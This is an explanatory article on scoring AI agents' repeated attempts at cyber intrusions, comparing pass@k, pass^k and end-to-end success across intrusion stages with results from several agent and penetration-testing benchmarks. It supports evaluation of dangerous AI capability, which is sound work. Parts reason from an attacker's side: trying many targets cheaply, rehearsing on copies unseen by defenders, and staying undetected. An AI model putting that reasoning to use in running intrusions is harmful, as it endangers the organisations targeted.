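# Reliability metrics such as pass^k for multi-stage cyber operations

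## The stages of an intrusion and the ways of scoring repeated attempts

A network intrusion is an outsider's unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually to steal data, damage systems or keep access for later. AI agents (language models that can run commands, read the results and decide what to do next) now do parts of this work, and researchers want to know how close an agent is to completing a whole intrusion alone. To find out, they give it the same task many times on a test system, count the successes and turn the counts into a score. The same agent can score anywhere from near zero to near one depending on the scoring method, so the choice of method strongly affects how dangerous the agent looks.

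### How an intrusion divides into stages

Four stages are common in intrusions. In reconnaissance, the intruder gathers information about the target's machines, software and staff. In exploitation, the intruder uses a software flaw or a person's mistake to run code on a machine inside the target's network. That code often has only an ordinary user's permissions, so in privilege escalation the intruder obtains higher ones, such as an administrator's. In persistence, the intruder sets up a way to keep access even if the machine restarts or a password changes.

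Tests of agents often give credit for individual steps, such as finding a particular password. One stage may contain many such steps.

Security specialists mostly describe intrusions with one of two frameworks. The older is the "kill chain" of Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, which Portland State University's *Adversary Models* dates to 2011. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper whose online copy is later than the original, took the idea from American military targeting doctrine, where a failure at any point interrupts the whole process. Their chain has seven phases:

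1. reconnaissance;
2. weaponization, in which the intruder builds the malicious file;
3. delivery of that file to the target;
4. exploitation;
5. installation of a lasting way in;
6. command and control, a channel through which the intruder directs the captured machine;
7. actions on objectives, such as copying data out.

The intruder must complete the first six phases in order before they can act on their goal. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain* still presents the phases as steps an adversary must complete. The model was meant to encourage defenders, who need to stop the intruder at only one point.

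Hutchins and colleagues also expected attackers to keep returning after being stopped, trying "intrusion after intrusion" and adjusting after each failure. In their example, one group makes three attempts within seven months. The second attempt exploits the same software flaw as the first but changes the delivery, which gets it past the detection that had worked before. Hutchins and colleagues counted this repetition as a weakness of the attacker, since each failed attempt gives defenders something to recognise next time. Their paper describes both a chain that breaks if any link fails and an attacker who keeps coming back, and these favour opposite choices of metric.

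The second framework is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American research organisation MITRE compiles, mainly from public reports of real intrusions. Its top level consists of "tactics", which are goals such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine. MITRE currently lists 15 of them for business networks. Many texts still give 14, the number before MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026 (*Updates*, 2026). Unlike the phases of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an intrusion may not include all of them, because an attacker's goals change along the way. An intruder who gains an administrator's rights on one machine may move to a second and have to gain them again there.

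The four stages fit the two frameworks only loosely:

| Stage | What the intruder gains | Nearest kill chain phase | Nearest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of the target | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Exploitation | Code running on a machine inside | Exploitation | Initial Access, Execution |
| Privilege escalation | Higher permissions | None of its own | Privilege Escalation |
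| Persistence | A foothold that lasts | Installation | Persistence |

An intrusion has four, seven, or up to fifteen stages, depending on who divides it. When someone multiplies success rates across stages, the number of factors in the product is therefore partly a matter of choice.

### Why the same agent passes and fails the same task

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random from candidates weighted by probability. Each choice depends on the text so far, so a single different token can lead two runs with the same starting point to follow different plans.

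*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much results vary between repeated runs. The study used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems whose solutions automated tests can check. It collected 60,000 runs from three models in two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each combination of model, scaffold and settings went through the whole benchmark ten times. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The gap between the best and worst overall scores across the ten passes was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

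An agent's scores can vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model always choose the most likely token. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues at this setting, one agent solved 18.2% of the problems on its worst pass and 21.4% on its best. Rounding errors in the arithmetic, and the way servers process many requests together, can change which token the model chooses when two are almost equally likely. Small differences in how quickly tools respond can add further variation.

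An agent's ability at a given task is therefore best described by a probability. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat each run as the toss of a weighted coin, with a fixed but unknown chance of success, p, for that agent on that task. More runs give a more accurate estimate of p. This model requires the runs to be independent, so each must start with nothing left over from the one before.

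### The metrics and their estimators

With a coin of known weight, the metrics are short formulas. For a single task:

- pass@1 is the average share of single runs that succeed, which is p itself.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- pass^k (read "pass power k") is the probability that all k runs succeed, p^k.

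At k = 1, all three are equal. As k grows, pass@k rises towards one and pass^k falls towards zero, unless p is zero or one.

Best-of-k is the result of the best of k runs. If a test can tell which runs succeeded, best-of-k equals pass@k, because the best run succeeds whenever any run does. Without such a test, someone has to guess which run to keep and may keep a failure. Best-of-k also works for scores that give partial credit. For example, if three runs complete 4, 9 and 6 steps of a task, the best-of-3 is 9.

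In practice p is unknown, and the evaluator has n runs of which c succeeded. The standard estimators are

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and equals zero when b is larger than a. Both formulas amount to counting. Take every possible group of k different runs out of the n. The first formula is the share of groups in which every run succeeded, and the second is the share in which at least one did. Both are unbiased, which means that if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times, the estimates would average out to the true value.

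Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, so its pass@1 is 0.30. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. All three runs fail in 35 of these groups, so pass@3, the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, is 1 − 35/120 ≈ 0.71. All three runs succeed in only one group, so pass^3, the estimated chance that all three attempts succeed, is 1/120 ≈ 0.008.

A cruder way to estimate pass^3 is to cube the observed success rate, which gives 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, more than three times the other figure. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025), a widely accessible explainer, gives this method as the formula for pass^k, written (c/n)^k. The formula is flawed because it can count the same run more than once. Cubing 0.3 is the same as drawing three runs from the ten and putting each one back before the next draw. That gives 1,000 possible sequences, of which 27 contain only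 successes. But 21 of those 27 include a repeated run, and a successful run counts as a success every time it is drawn. Excluding all sequences with repeats leaves 720, of which 6 contain only successes, or 1/120.

An agent whose true chance of success is exactly 0.3 has a true pass^3 of 0.027, but 0.008 is still the better estimate from three successes in ten runs because ten runs of such an agent do not always contain three successes. Sometimes there are five, and the unbiased estimate is 0.083; sometimes there are two, and it is zero. Over many repetitions these estimates average 0.027, while those from the cruder formula average about 0.047. Milletarì and Kundu trace the excess to the shape of the power curve, which raises the estimate more after lucky results than it lowers it after unlucky ones. The excess can change the conclusion with ten runs or fewer, but it nearly disappears with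 many. In Schmid's example of 70 successes in 100 runs, the unbiased formula gives 0.339 and the cruder one gives 0.343.

Neither formula removes the uncertainty of a small sample. An agent that fails all ten runs scores zero on every metric, but its true chance of success may still be 5% or 10%.

A benchmark usually has many tasks, and the evaluator should compute the metric for each task before averaging over the tasks. If an agent always succeeds on one of two tasks and always fails on the other, its pass@1, pass^3 and pass@3 are all 0.5, because repetition changes nothing on either task. Applying the formulas to the average success rate of 0.5 would instead give a pass^3 of 0.125 and a pass@3 of 0.875.

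Real results lie between these extremes. One coding agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The gap between pass@k and pass^k therefore depends on both luck within each task and differences in difficulty between tasks, and telling how much is due to each requires the results for individual tasks.

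### From code generation to customer service

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, and its unbiased estimator comes from a 2021 paper on the subject by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI. For example, a model writes fifty versions of a program, automated tests check them all, and the programmer keeps one that passes. The other forty-nine use some computing time but do no harm. When checking is this easy, the chance of at least one success is very nearly what the user cares about.

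Pass^k comes from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a customer service benchmark published in 2024 by researchers at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents using AI. The agent talks with a simulated customer, follows a written company policy and changes records in a database, for example to exchange an item in an order. In real customer service, each customer gets one run, there is no test to pick out a good attempt, and a mistaken refund goes out before anyone notices. A company that handles the same kind of request thousands of times wants to know whether the agent gets it right every time, which a high pass@k does not show.

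The first results showed why a new metric seemed necessary. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* records 87.1% on the retail tasks for Meta's model Muse Glimmer, from Meta's own tests in October 2026. That score is an average over four runs, so it should be compared with GPT-4o's 61% rather than its pass^8. Scores from different years are not always comparable, because some of the original tasks were faulty. A wrong answer key, for example, can make a perfectly consistent agent fail every run. Sierra has since corrected many of the faulty tasks, and researchers at Princeton, who maintain a leaderboard for agents, went further with the airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* keeps 26 of the original 50 and leaves out those with wrong answer keys or impossible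 requests.

For repeated success, the closest current comparison is Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office and customer-service tasks, retail among them. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each task and reset the databases before every run. Three of their results show how far apart the metrics can be:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
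| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 is much more consistent than GPT-4o was. It succeeded in all twenty runs on nearly half its tasks, while GPT-4o succeeded in all eight runs on a quarter of a different set of tasks. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on a single run and by 30 points when all twenty runs must succeed. The small model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of tasks at least once in twenty runs (pass@20), but it solved few of them every time.

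Training a model can also change one metric while leaving another almost the same. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training on tasks of this kind. In the banking scenario, its single-run success rose from 48% to 62%. Across the whole benchmark, pass^20 rose but pass@20 barely changed, so training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that none of these metrics can replace the others and recommend reporting them together.

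### Which number bears on an intrusion?

That advice suits a general report on an agent's performance, but when the scores conflict, it isn't enough to judge whether an agent could break into a company's network on its own. An agent like Qwen3.8-27B, with the same spread of scores on hacking tasks, would look alarming by pass@20 and almost harmless by pass^20.

An intrusion only partly resembles customer service and code generation, the settings that produced these metrics. As in customer service, a mistake can be final, since a clumsy move may alert the defenders and failure at one stage can end the operation. This is a reason to use pass^k. As in code generation, the attacker usually knows when something has worked and may need to succeed only once, against one target out of many, which is a reason to use pass@k, or best-of-k. But an intrusion also has different stages, each of which may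 be hard for different reasons. Pass^k and pass@k score repeated runs of the same task, and an agent that always manages reconnaissance may never manage privilege escalation. Some evaluators would therefore estimate the chance of success at each stage separately and combine the results.

A more direct measurement is to run the agent in a cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence) and record how often it achieves end-to-end success, meaning that it completes every stage within one run. All the metrics above can then apply to the whole intrusion, with each run counted as one attempt. However, the range's designers must decide in advance whether an agent that fails at a stage may retry that stage with its earlier progress intact or has to go back to the beginning, a question that real networks leave open. Neither pass@k nor pass^k covers retries that keep earlier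 progress, because both assume a fresh start each time.

Which best predicts whether an AI agent can carry out an entire intrusion without human help: the chance that it succeeds every time, the chance that it succeeds at least once, or a separate estimate for each stage?

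## The case for consistency: every stage has to succeed

An intruder who gets into a company's network but never gains administrator rights has often achieved little. Supporters of pass^k argue from cases like this that, in an operation with many stages, an agent that completes most stages most of the time may rarely finish. They therefore consider a score that rewards occasional success the wrong guide to what an agent can do on its own.

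### Multiplying across stages

Take an invented agent that succeeds at reconnaissance 90% of the time, at exploitation 50%, at privilege escalation 60% and at persistence 80%. It tries each stage once, and a failure ends the run. If the stages are independent, so that success at one leaves the odds at the next unchanged, the chance of end-to-end success is the product of the four rates:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.216

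Out of 1,000 runs, 900 get through reconnaissance, 450 also get through exploitation, 270 then gain higher permissions, and 216 complete the final stage. Nearly four in five runs fail, even though the four stages' success rates average 70% and none is below 50%.

Longer operations require even higher reliability at each step. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tests them on a simulated 32-step attack on a company. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent with a 95% success rate per step would finish only 19% of its runs (0.95^32). At 99% per step it would finish 72%, and it would need 97.9% per step for a 50% chance of finishing.

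Tests of single steps can easily miss small differences in reliability that become large over a whole operation. In twenty tries at one step, an agent with a 95% success rate succeeds 19 times on average, and an agent with a 99% success rate succeeds almost 20 times. At these rates, the second agent completes a 32-step operation almost four times as often as the first.

Real steps differ in difficulty, so a longer task can be easier than a shorter one. In Thinkingbox, the benchmark of office and customer-service tasks, travel bookings take 8.8 actions on average and car-insurance requests take 4.7. But Li and colleagues found that 14 models averaged 40% success on the bookings and 33% on the insurance requests in single runs. The powers of 0.95 and 0.99 show how errors accumulate, but the number of steps alone is not enough to predict a success rate.

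### When stages are not independent

The product depends on the assumption of independence, which one experiment allows us to check. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, gave four models 100 runs each against the same deliberately vulnerable server, which hosted a web shop, a remote login service and a file server. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. The experiment is useful because it has so many runs. A survey that Erdem cites found that earlier studies of this kind typically reported between one and ten per model.

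The first three columns of figures below give the share of runs in which each model compromised each service. The fourth is their product, which is the share of runs in which the model would be expected to compromise all three services if the successes were independent. The last column gives the share in which it actually did.

| Model | Web shop | Remote login | File server | Predicted, all three | Observed, all three |
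|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 63% | 61% | 27% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 83% | 98% | 56% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-coder-14b | 44% | 42% | 79% | 15% | 25% |

The prediction is right for GPT-4o-mini and too low for the other models. Gemini and Claude compromised all three services as often as they compromised the file server, which was the service they compromised least often. The rate for all three together cannot be higher than that.

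The failures clustered because some problems spoil a whole run. An outage at Claude's provider cut short 39 of its runs, most of them before Claude had compromised anything, and the other 61 all succeeded. Gemini compromised nothing in eight of its runs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that agents adapt to intermediate results. This also makes the stages of an intrusion depend on one another. For example, thorough reconnaissance could make exploitation easier.

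An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring each stage only in the runs that completed the earlier ones. The product of these conditional rates equals the end-to-end rate, whether or not the stages are independent. The four-stage example is best read this way, with privilege escalation succeeding in 60% of the runs where exploitation worked.

Rates from separate sources come with no such guarantee. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the harm AI could do, multiplies estimates for each phase of an attack that takes over a company's domain (the system that manages its accounts and machines). The product is 0.084. The paper's totals use a more direct estimate of the same completion rate, 0.60, which is about seven times as high. The paper leaves the discrepancy as an open question.

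Multiplying the stages' success rates can make a long operation look harder than it is. This casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the case for consistency, because a run still ends if a stage fails and can't be retried.

### How best-of-k flatters an agent

An agent that gets through a stage half the time has a pass@5 of 97%, because all five runs fail only once in 32. If an operation has four such stages in a row, the agent finishes it in 6% of single runs. A reader who sees 97% beside each stage may expect the agent to finish nearly always, and even multiplying the four scores gives 88%.

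The agent with stage success rates of 90%, 50%, 60% and 80% has pass@5 scores that multiply to 96%, while its chance of finishing a run is 21.6%. The 96% would be correct if an attacker had five tries at every stage and kept all earlier progress, but a high pass@5 is not evidence that a real network would allow this.

Partial credit can mislead in a similar way. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, a program that uses a language model for penetration testing (authorised break-ins to find weaknesses). The newer version, which runs on Claude, completed attacks that the older one did not. The older version completed roughly half the subtasks on machines that it never fully compromised, so a score based on subtasks would give it about half credit for attacks that failed.

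Several writers therefore prefer pass^k for agents that work unattended. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is 97%, but its pass^3 is 34%. The paper calls pass^k the "true measure of production readiness" when no human is involved. Brooker (2026), an Amazon Web Services engineer who works on AI agents, criticizes pass@k more bluntly in a post titled *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*.

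Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a person reviewing an assistant's work can catch a mistake before it takes effect, but an unattended agent has no reviewer. An agent that handles 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. The same applies to an agent that attempts an intrusion alone, because nobody is there to notice its mistakes before the defenders do.

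### Consistency and peak ability

On a single task, pass^k adds no information to pass@1, because both depend only on p, the agent's chance of success in one run. The agent with the higher p therefore scores higher on every metric. The gap between 97% and 34% for the flight-booking agent follows from its 70% success rate. Pass^k becomes informative when an evaluator averages it over many tasks, because two agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores if their success rates vary differently across tasks.

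The Thinkingbox results contain a striking pair. In single runs, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are too close to separate, but their successes fall in very different places across the 507 tasks:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Solved in some runs | Solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

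For about three quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra either always succeeds or always fails. Kimi-K3 can complete almost every task, but seldom reliably. Of the 18 models that Li and colleagues tested, Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 and GPT-6 Astra ranks eleventh. On pass^20, GPT-6 Astra ranks second, within the margin of error of first-place Claude Opus 5, and Kimi-K3 drops to sixth.

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although it solved only 13.4% of tasks in all twenty runs. The higher figure comes from a cruder formula, (c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n runs. They chose it because the unbiased formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models indistinguishable on hard tasks. However, the cruder formula gives a task with 19 successes in 20 runs a 36% chance of twenty straight successes. This adds about four points to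 Kimi-K3's score, because it solved many tasks in some runs but not all. GPT-6 Astra has fewer such tasks, and its score rises only from 45.6% to 46.9%. It leads Kimi-K3 by about 30 points with either formula.

Rabanser and colleagues found a similar split between ability and consistency across 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each model five times per task on two benchmarks: the 26 airline tasks of τ-bench that remain once the faulty ones are left out, and 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero. Their measure of consistency for each task is

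(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36.

Consistency by this measure was low across the models. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated a broader reliability score that combines consistency with other qualities, such as whether an agent copes with a reworded request and whether its stated confidence matches its results. Over the 24 months, that score rose only slightly while accuracy climbed. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

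Rabanser's team at Princeton University found that small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. A Princeton summary of the study attributes this to larger models having more ways to approach a task. The consistency formula may also contribute, because a weak model that fails the same tasks every time scores well. An agent that never managed privilege escalation, for example, would be perfectly consistent at it. High consistency in this sense does not make an intruder dangerous, whereas a high pass^k at least requires success.

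As long as agents are imperfect, two with equal accuracy can fail in quite different patterns. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is necessarily consistent, which might suggest that consistency will follow as models improve. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that new benchmarks keep getting harder as agents get better.

Neither study involves hacking, and the evidence from security tests is thinner. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) ran each task three times. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, succeeded on all three attempts for 75% of the tasks. CheckMate, a system that adds a structured planning engine to a language model, did so for every task. This suggests that consistency depends on the software around a model as well as on the model. But a fairly reliable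 agent could also score 75%. An agent with a 91% chance of success on each attempt would be expected to succeed all three times on about 75% of tasks.

Pass^k also magnifies faults in the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4's 61 successes in Erdem's 100 runs give a pass^5 of 8%. Excluding the 39 runs that the outage interrupted raises the estimate to 100%. Pass@1 also rises, from 61% to 100%, but an evaluator who blamed the model for the interrupted runs would underestimate it much more with pass^5.

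A hundred runs against one server don't show how an agent would do against others. Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the problem with simulated data for 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as independent made the standard error, the typical size of an estimate's error, look about a third of its true size. More runs improve the estimate for the tasks already in the test, but reducing the uncertainty about new tasks requires testing more tasks.

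### Three meanings of consistency

Pass^k measures something real, but it is less clear whether it is the right metric for an intrusion. The main objection is that pass@1 on an end-to-end task already requires every stage to succeed. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes reconnaissance, exploitation, privilege escalation and persistence. The 21.6% in the four-stage example is the pass@1 of the whole operation. Thinkingbox also counts a run as a failure if any check fails, before pass^20 is computed.

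Applying pass^k to the whole operation adds a second requirement, that every one of k separate operations succeeds. Much of the confusion arises because people use "consistency" for three different things, which the example agent manages at very different rates:

| What has to succeed | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four different stages, once each (pass@1 of the operation) | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 21.6% |
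| Exploitation alone, in four fresh runs (pass^4 of a stage) | 0.5^4 | 6.3% |
| The whole operation, in four fresh runs (pass^4 of the operation) | 0.216^4 | 0.2% |

The last calculation requires sixteen successes at individual stages, four in each of four operations. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, uses a similar score, pass^3, which requires every decision to be correct on all three attempts. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 31%, although it got every decision right in at least one attempt on 54%. Readers cannot tell from the 31% alone how much of the shortfall comes from hard decisions within each attempt and how much from variation between attempts.

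*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed standard for testing agents, shifts from success on the first attempt to success on every attempt partway through its argument. It starts from the expectation that unsupervised agents work the first time, and concludes that the appropriate metric is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The chance of success on the first attempt is pass@1. In the paper's example, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is about 34%, which would fit an agent with a pass@1 of about 70%.

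Using pass^k is harmless in customer service, because every customer's request is a new first attempt and the company wants them all to go well. An intruder with one target needs only one operation to work. Judging that intruder by pass^4, the chance that four attempts at the operation all succeed, would lower the figure from about one in five to about one in five hundred.

The pass^k of a single stage looks more promising because, like the product rule, it multiplies chances of success together. If all four stages were equally hard and independent, the pass^4 of any one of them would equal the chance of completing the operation. In the example, the stages are not equally hard, and their pass^4 ranges from 6% for exploitation to 66% for reconnaissance.

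The need for every stage to succeed is a good reason to measure whole operations instead of crediting an agent with its best result at each stage. But it only supports using end-to-end pass@1. Pass^k is justified only if the attacker has to succeed repeatedly.

### Attackers who must succeed every time

An attacker who wants to read a company's email for a month has to keep access on all thirty days. If access survives each day with a probability of 98%, it lasts the month with a probability of 0.98^30, or about 55%. The 2% chance of losing access on a given day, if it has lasted until then, is called a hazard rate. As long as this rate stays constant, the calculation is the same as for pass^30, even though each day continues from the one before instead of being a fresh run of the task. Evaluators cannot measure the hazard rate with a test that stops once the agent has set up its foothold,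 however many times they repeat it.

The other case where pass^k applies literally is a plan that needs several operations to succeed together, such as disrupting three suppliers on the same day so that none can stand in for another. If the operations are independent, an agent with a 21.6% chance at each has about a 1% chance of succeeding at all three. It would need a 79% chance at each to have a 50% chance overall. The right score for such a plan is pass^3 of the whole operation, and an agent like Kimi-K3, which has many successes it cannot reliably repeat, would be a poor choice.

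The pass^k metric counts every failure alike, whether the agent gives up quietly or sets off an alarm that ruins the other operations. How much a failure matters depends on the attacker's plan. An attacker who can fail without serious consequences and move on to another target has little need to succeed every time.

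## The case for counting any success: attackers can try again

A criminal gang seeking a ransom may not care which company pays. If the gang tries ten companies and gets into one, it may have lost only some time and computing on the other nine. For attackers like this, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, seems a much better guide than pass^k.

Intruders also usually know when an attempt has worked, for example because a command runs on the target's machine or a stolen password opens an account. Best-of-k therefore equals pass@k here.

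### Ten targets instead of one

The agent in the four-stage example completes 21.6% of its operations. Suppose an attacker points it at ten companies, with the same chance of success at each and no connection between the outcomes. The chance that all ten operations fail is

0.784^10 ≈ 0.088

so the attacker has a 91% chance of at least one success. The chance that all ten succeed is about 2 in ten million. Both figures describe the same agent.

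The first success takes 1/0.216, or about 4.6, operations on average. Three operations give slightly better than even odds, and thirteen give 96%.

Even a very weak agent can be dangerous if it is cheap to run repeatedly. An agent that completes 1% of its operations has a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 tries. An evaluator who ran the same agent five times would have a 95% chance of seeing no successes. Few evaluators can afford hundreds of runs per task, so a published pass@5 may understate what an attacker with hundreds of targets could achieve.

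### An old saying and its arithmetic

Security specialists often say that defenders must be right every time and attackers only once. Roger Schell, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, published an early version in *Computer Security* (1979). He drew on his work with "tiger teams", groups authorized to try to break into military computers. In every test he took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days. He called patching an unbalanced contest, in which the designer has to find every hole and the enemy needs "but one remaining hole".

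Schell also noticed that new teams kept finding holes earlier teams had missed, and that an attacker could perfect a method on a similar computer before using it on the real one. Someone with an AI agent could also practice on a copy first, so that most of the failed runs happen where no defender sees them.

A similar line became famous in 1984, after the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a hotel bomb and said in a statement, "we only have to be lucky once". The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* reprints the statement.

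In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson explains why needing only one hole favours the attacker so heavily. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds thousands, but probably not that one. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of finding the attacker's, but his assumptions give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which is even worse for the defender.

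Both Schell and Anderson had in mind many different holes in one system. Course slides from the University of Twente quote a textbook version of the argument, in which the defender must defend all points and the attacker can choose the weakest. Pass@k is narrower because it covers repeated runs of one task. It reflects the attacker's advantage only as far as the runs differ, because ten runs that all search in the same place are little better than one.

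### The intruder's dilemma

In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Richard Bejtlich (2009), who writes about detecting intrusions, thought the saying left out the defender's advantage. He accepts that an intruder usually needs to exploit only one machine to endanger a whole network. But the defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start responding, and every further machine the intruder enters adds more signs. Bejtlich calls this the "Intruder's Dilemma". It applies only where defenders can see what is happening on their machines, and he admits that security teams often don't control those machines.

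A later TaoSecurity post, *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), adds that intruders generally cannot hide perfectly forever. Those who leave quickly or steal little are harder to detect, but defenders also prefer short visits and small thefts. Gaynor goes further in *The worst truism in information security*, calling the old saying untrue and arguing that with good monitoring, attackers are the ones who have to be perfect.

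The saying fits the stage before a break-in, when an attacker can try many entrances, and the reply fits the stage after it, when one slip may end the operation. Suppose the example agent's 21.6% chance of completing an operation doesn't account for detection, and each operation involves 100 actions inside the network, each with a 1% chance of alerting the defenders. The agent then has a 37% chance of staying hidden through all 100 actions (0.99^100), and its chance of completing an operation unnoticed falls to 7.9%.

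Against ten independent targets, that agent still has a 56% chance of at least one unnoticed success. The reply therefore weakens the case for pass@k only somewhat when the attacker has many targets and an alarm at one doesn't warn the others. It weakens the case much more when there is only one target.

### Two attempts at 104 challenges

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) shows how much a second attempt adds in penetration testing. The study used the XBOW benchmark, a set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. Each one hides a random piece of text that an agent can obtain only by breaking in, so it is clear whether a run succeeded. The researchers ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, through the full benchmark twice with each of three models.

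| Model | pass@1 (average) | pass@2 | Solved in both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 89.4% |

The last column is pass^2. For the two newer models, it is derived from the other counts by adding the successes in the two passes and subtracting the number of challenges solved at least once.

With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass, 59 of them both times, and another 22 only once. With GPT-5.5, results changed between passes on only six challenges. The gap between pass@2 and pass^2 shrank from 21 points to 6, so on this benchmark the choice of metric matters less for the newest of the three models. Dhakal and colleagues also let the newer models spend more on each challenge, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges within GPT-5's limit of $0.75 each.

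The second attempt helped GPT-5 less than it would have if every challenge had been equally hard for it. With a 67.3% chance of solving each challenge, its pass@2 would have been 89%. But it solved only 11 (32%) of the 34 challenges it had failed in the first pass, because those tended to be the harder ones for it.

A second attempt can also change which system scores higher. With GPT-5, the specialised hacking system MAPTA solved 76.9% of the challenges. Plain Codex scores higher than that with two passes but almost ten points lower with one. Dhakal and colleagues therefore base their direct comparison on single passes and treat pass@2 as a measure of coverage. Two passes of Codex also cost about $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's run.

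The XBOW applications are standalone, and no defenders respond to attacks on them. Breaking into one is closer to the exploitation stage of an intrusion than to a whole operation.

### The price of a success

An attacker with many possible targets may care less about the success rate than about what each success costs:

cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

If each operation in the four-stage example cost $50, a success would cost $50/0.216, or about $231, on average. Gaynor judges whether defenders are winning by whether a successful attack costs more than it yields. By that test, an unreliable agent can be a good investment for an attacker if it is cheap enough.

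In Dhakal and colleagues' results, Codex with GPT-5 solved 67% of challenges per pass at about $0.40 per success. OpenCode, another general coding agent, solved 53% with the same model, but at about $0.21 per success. Two passes of OpenCode solved 67 different challenges for $23.86, while one pass of Codex solved 70 for $27.71. Someone who could profit from any of the challenges would have little reason to pay for the more reliable agent. Someone who needs one of the harder challenges would have more reason to, because after two passes OpenCode had solved 14 fewer than Codex.

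The average in the formula has to include failed runs, or it will underestimate the cost of an attack. Failed runs are often the most expensive because the agent keeps searching. With GPT-5, successful Codex runs cost $0.15 on average and failed ones $0.51. With GPT-5.5, successful runs averaged $0.44 and failed ones $3.47.

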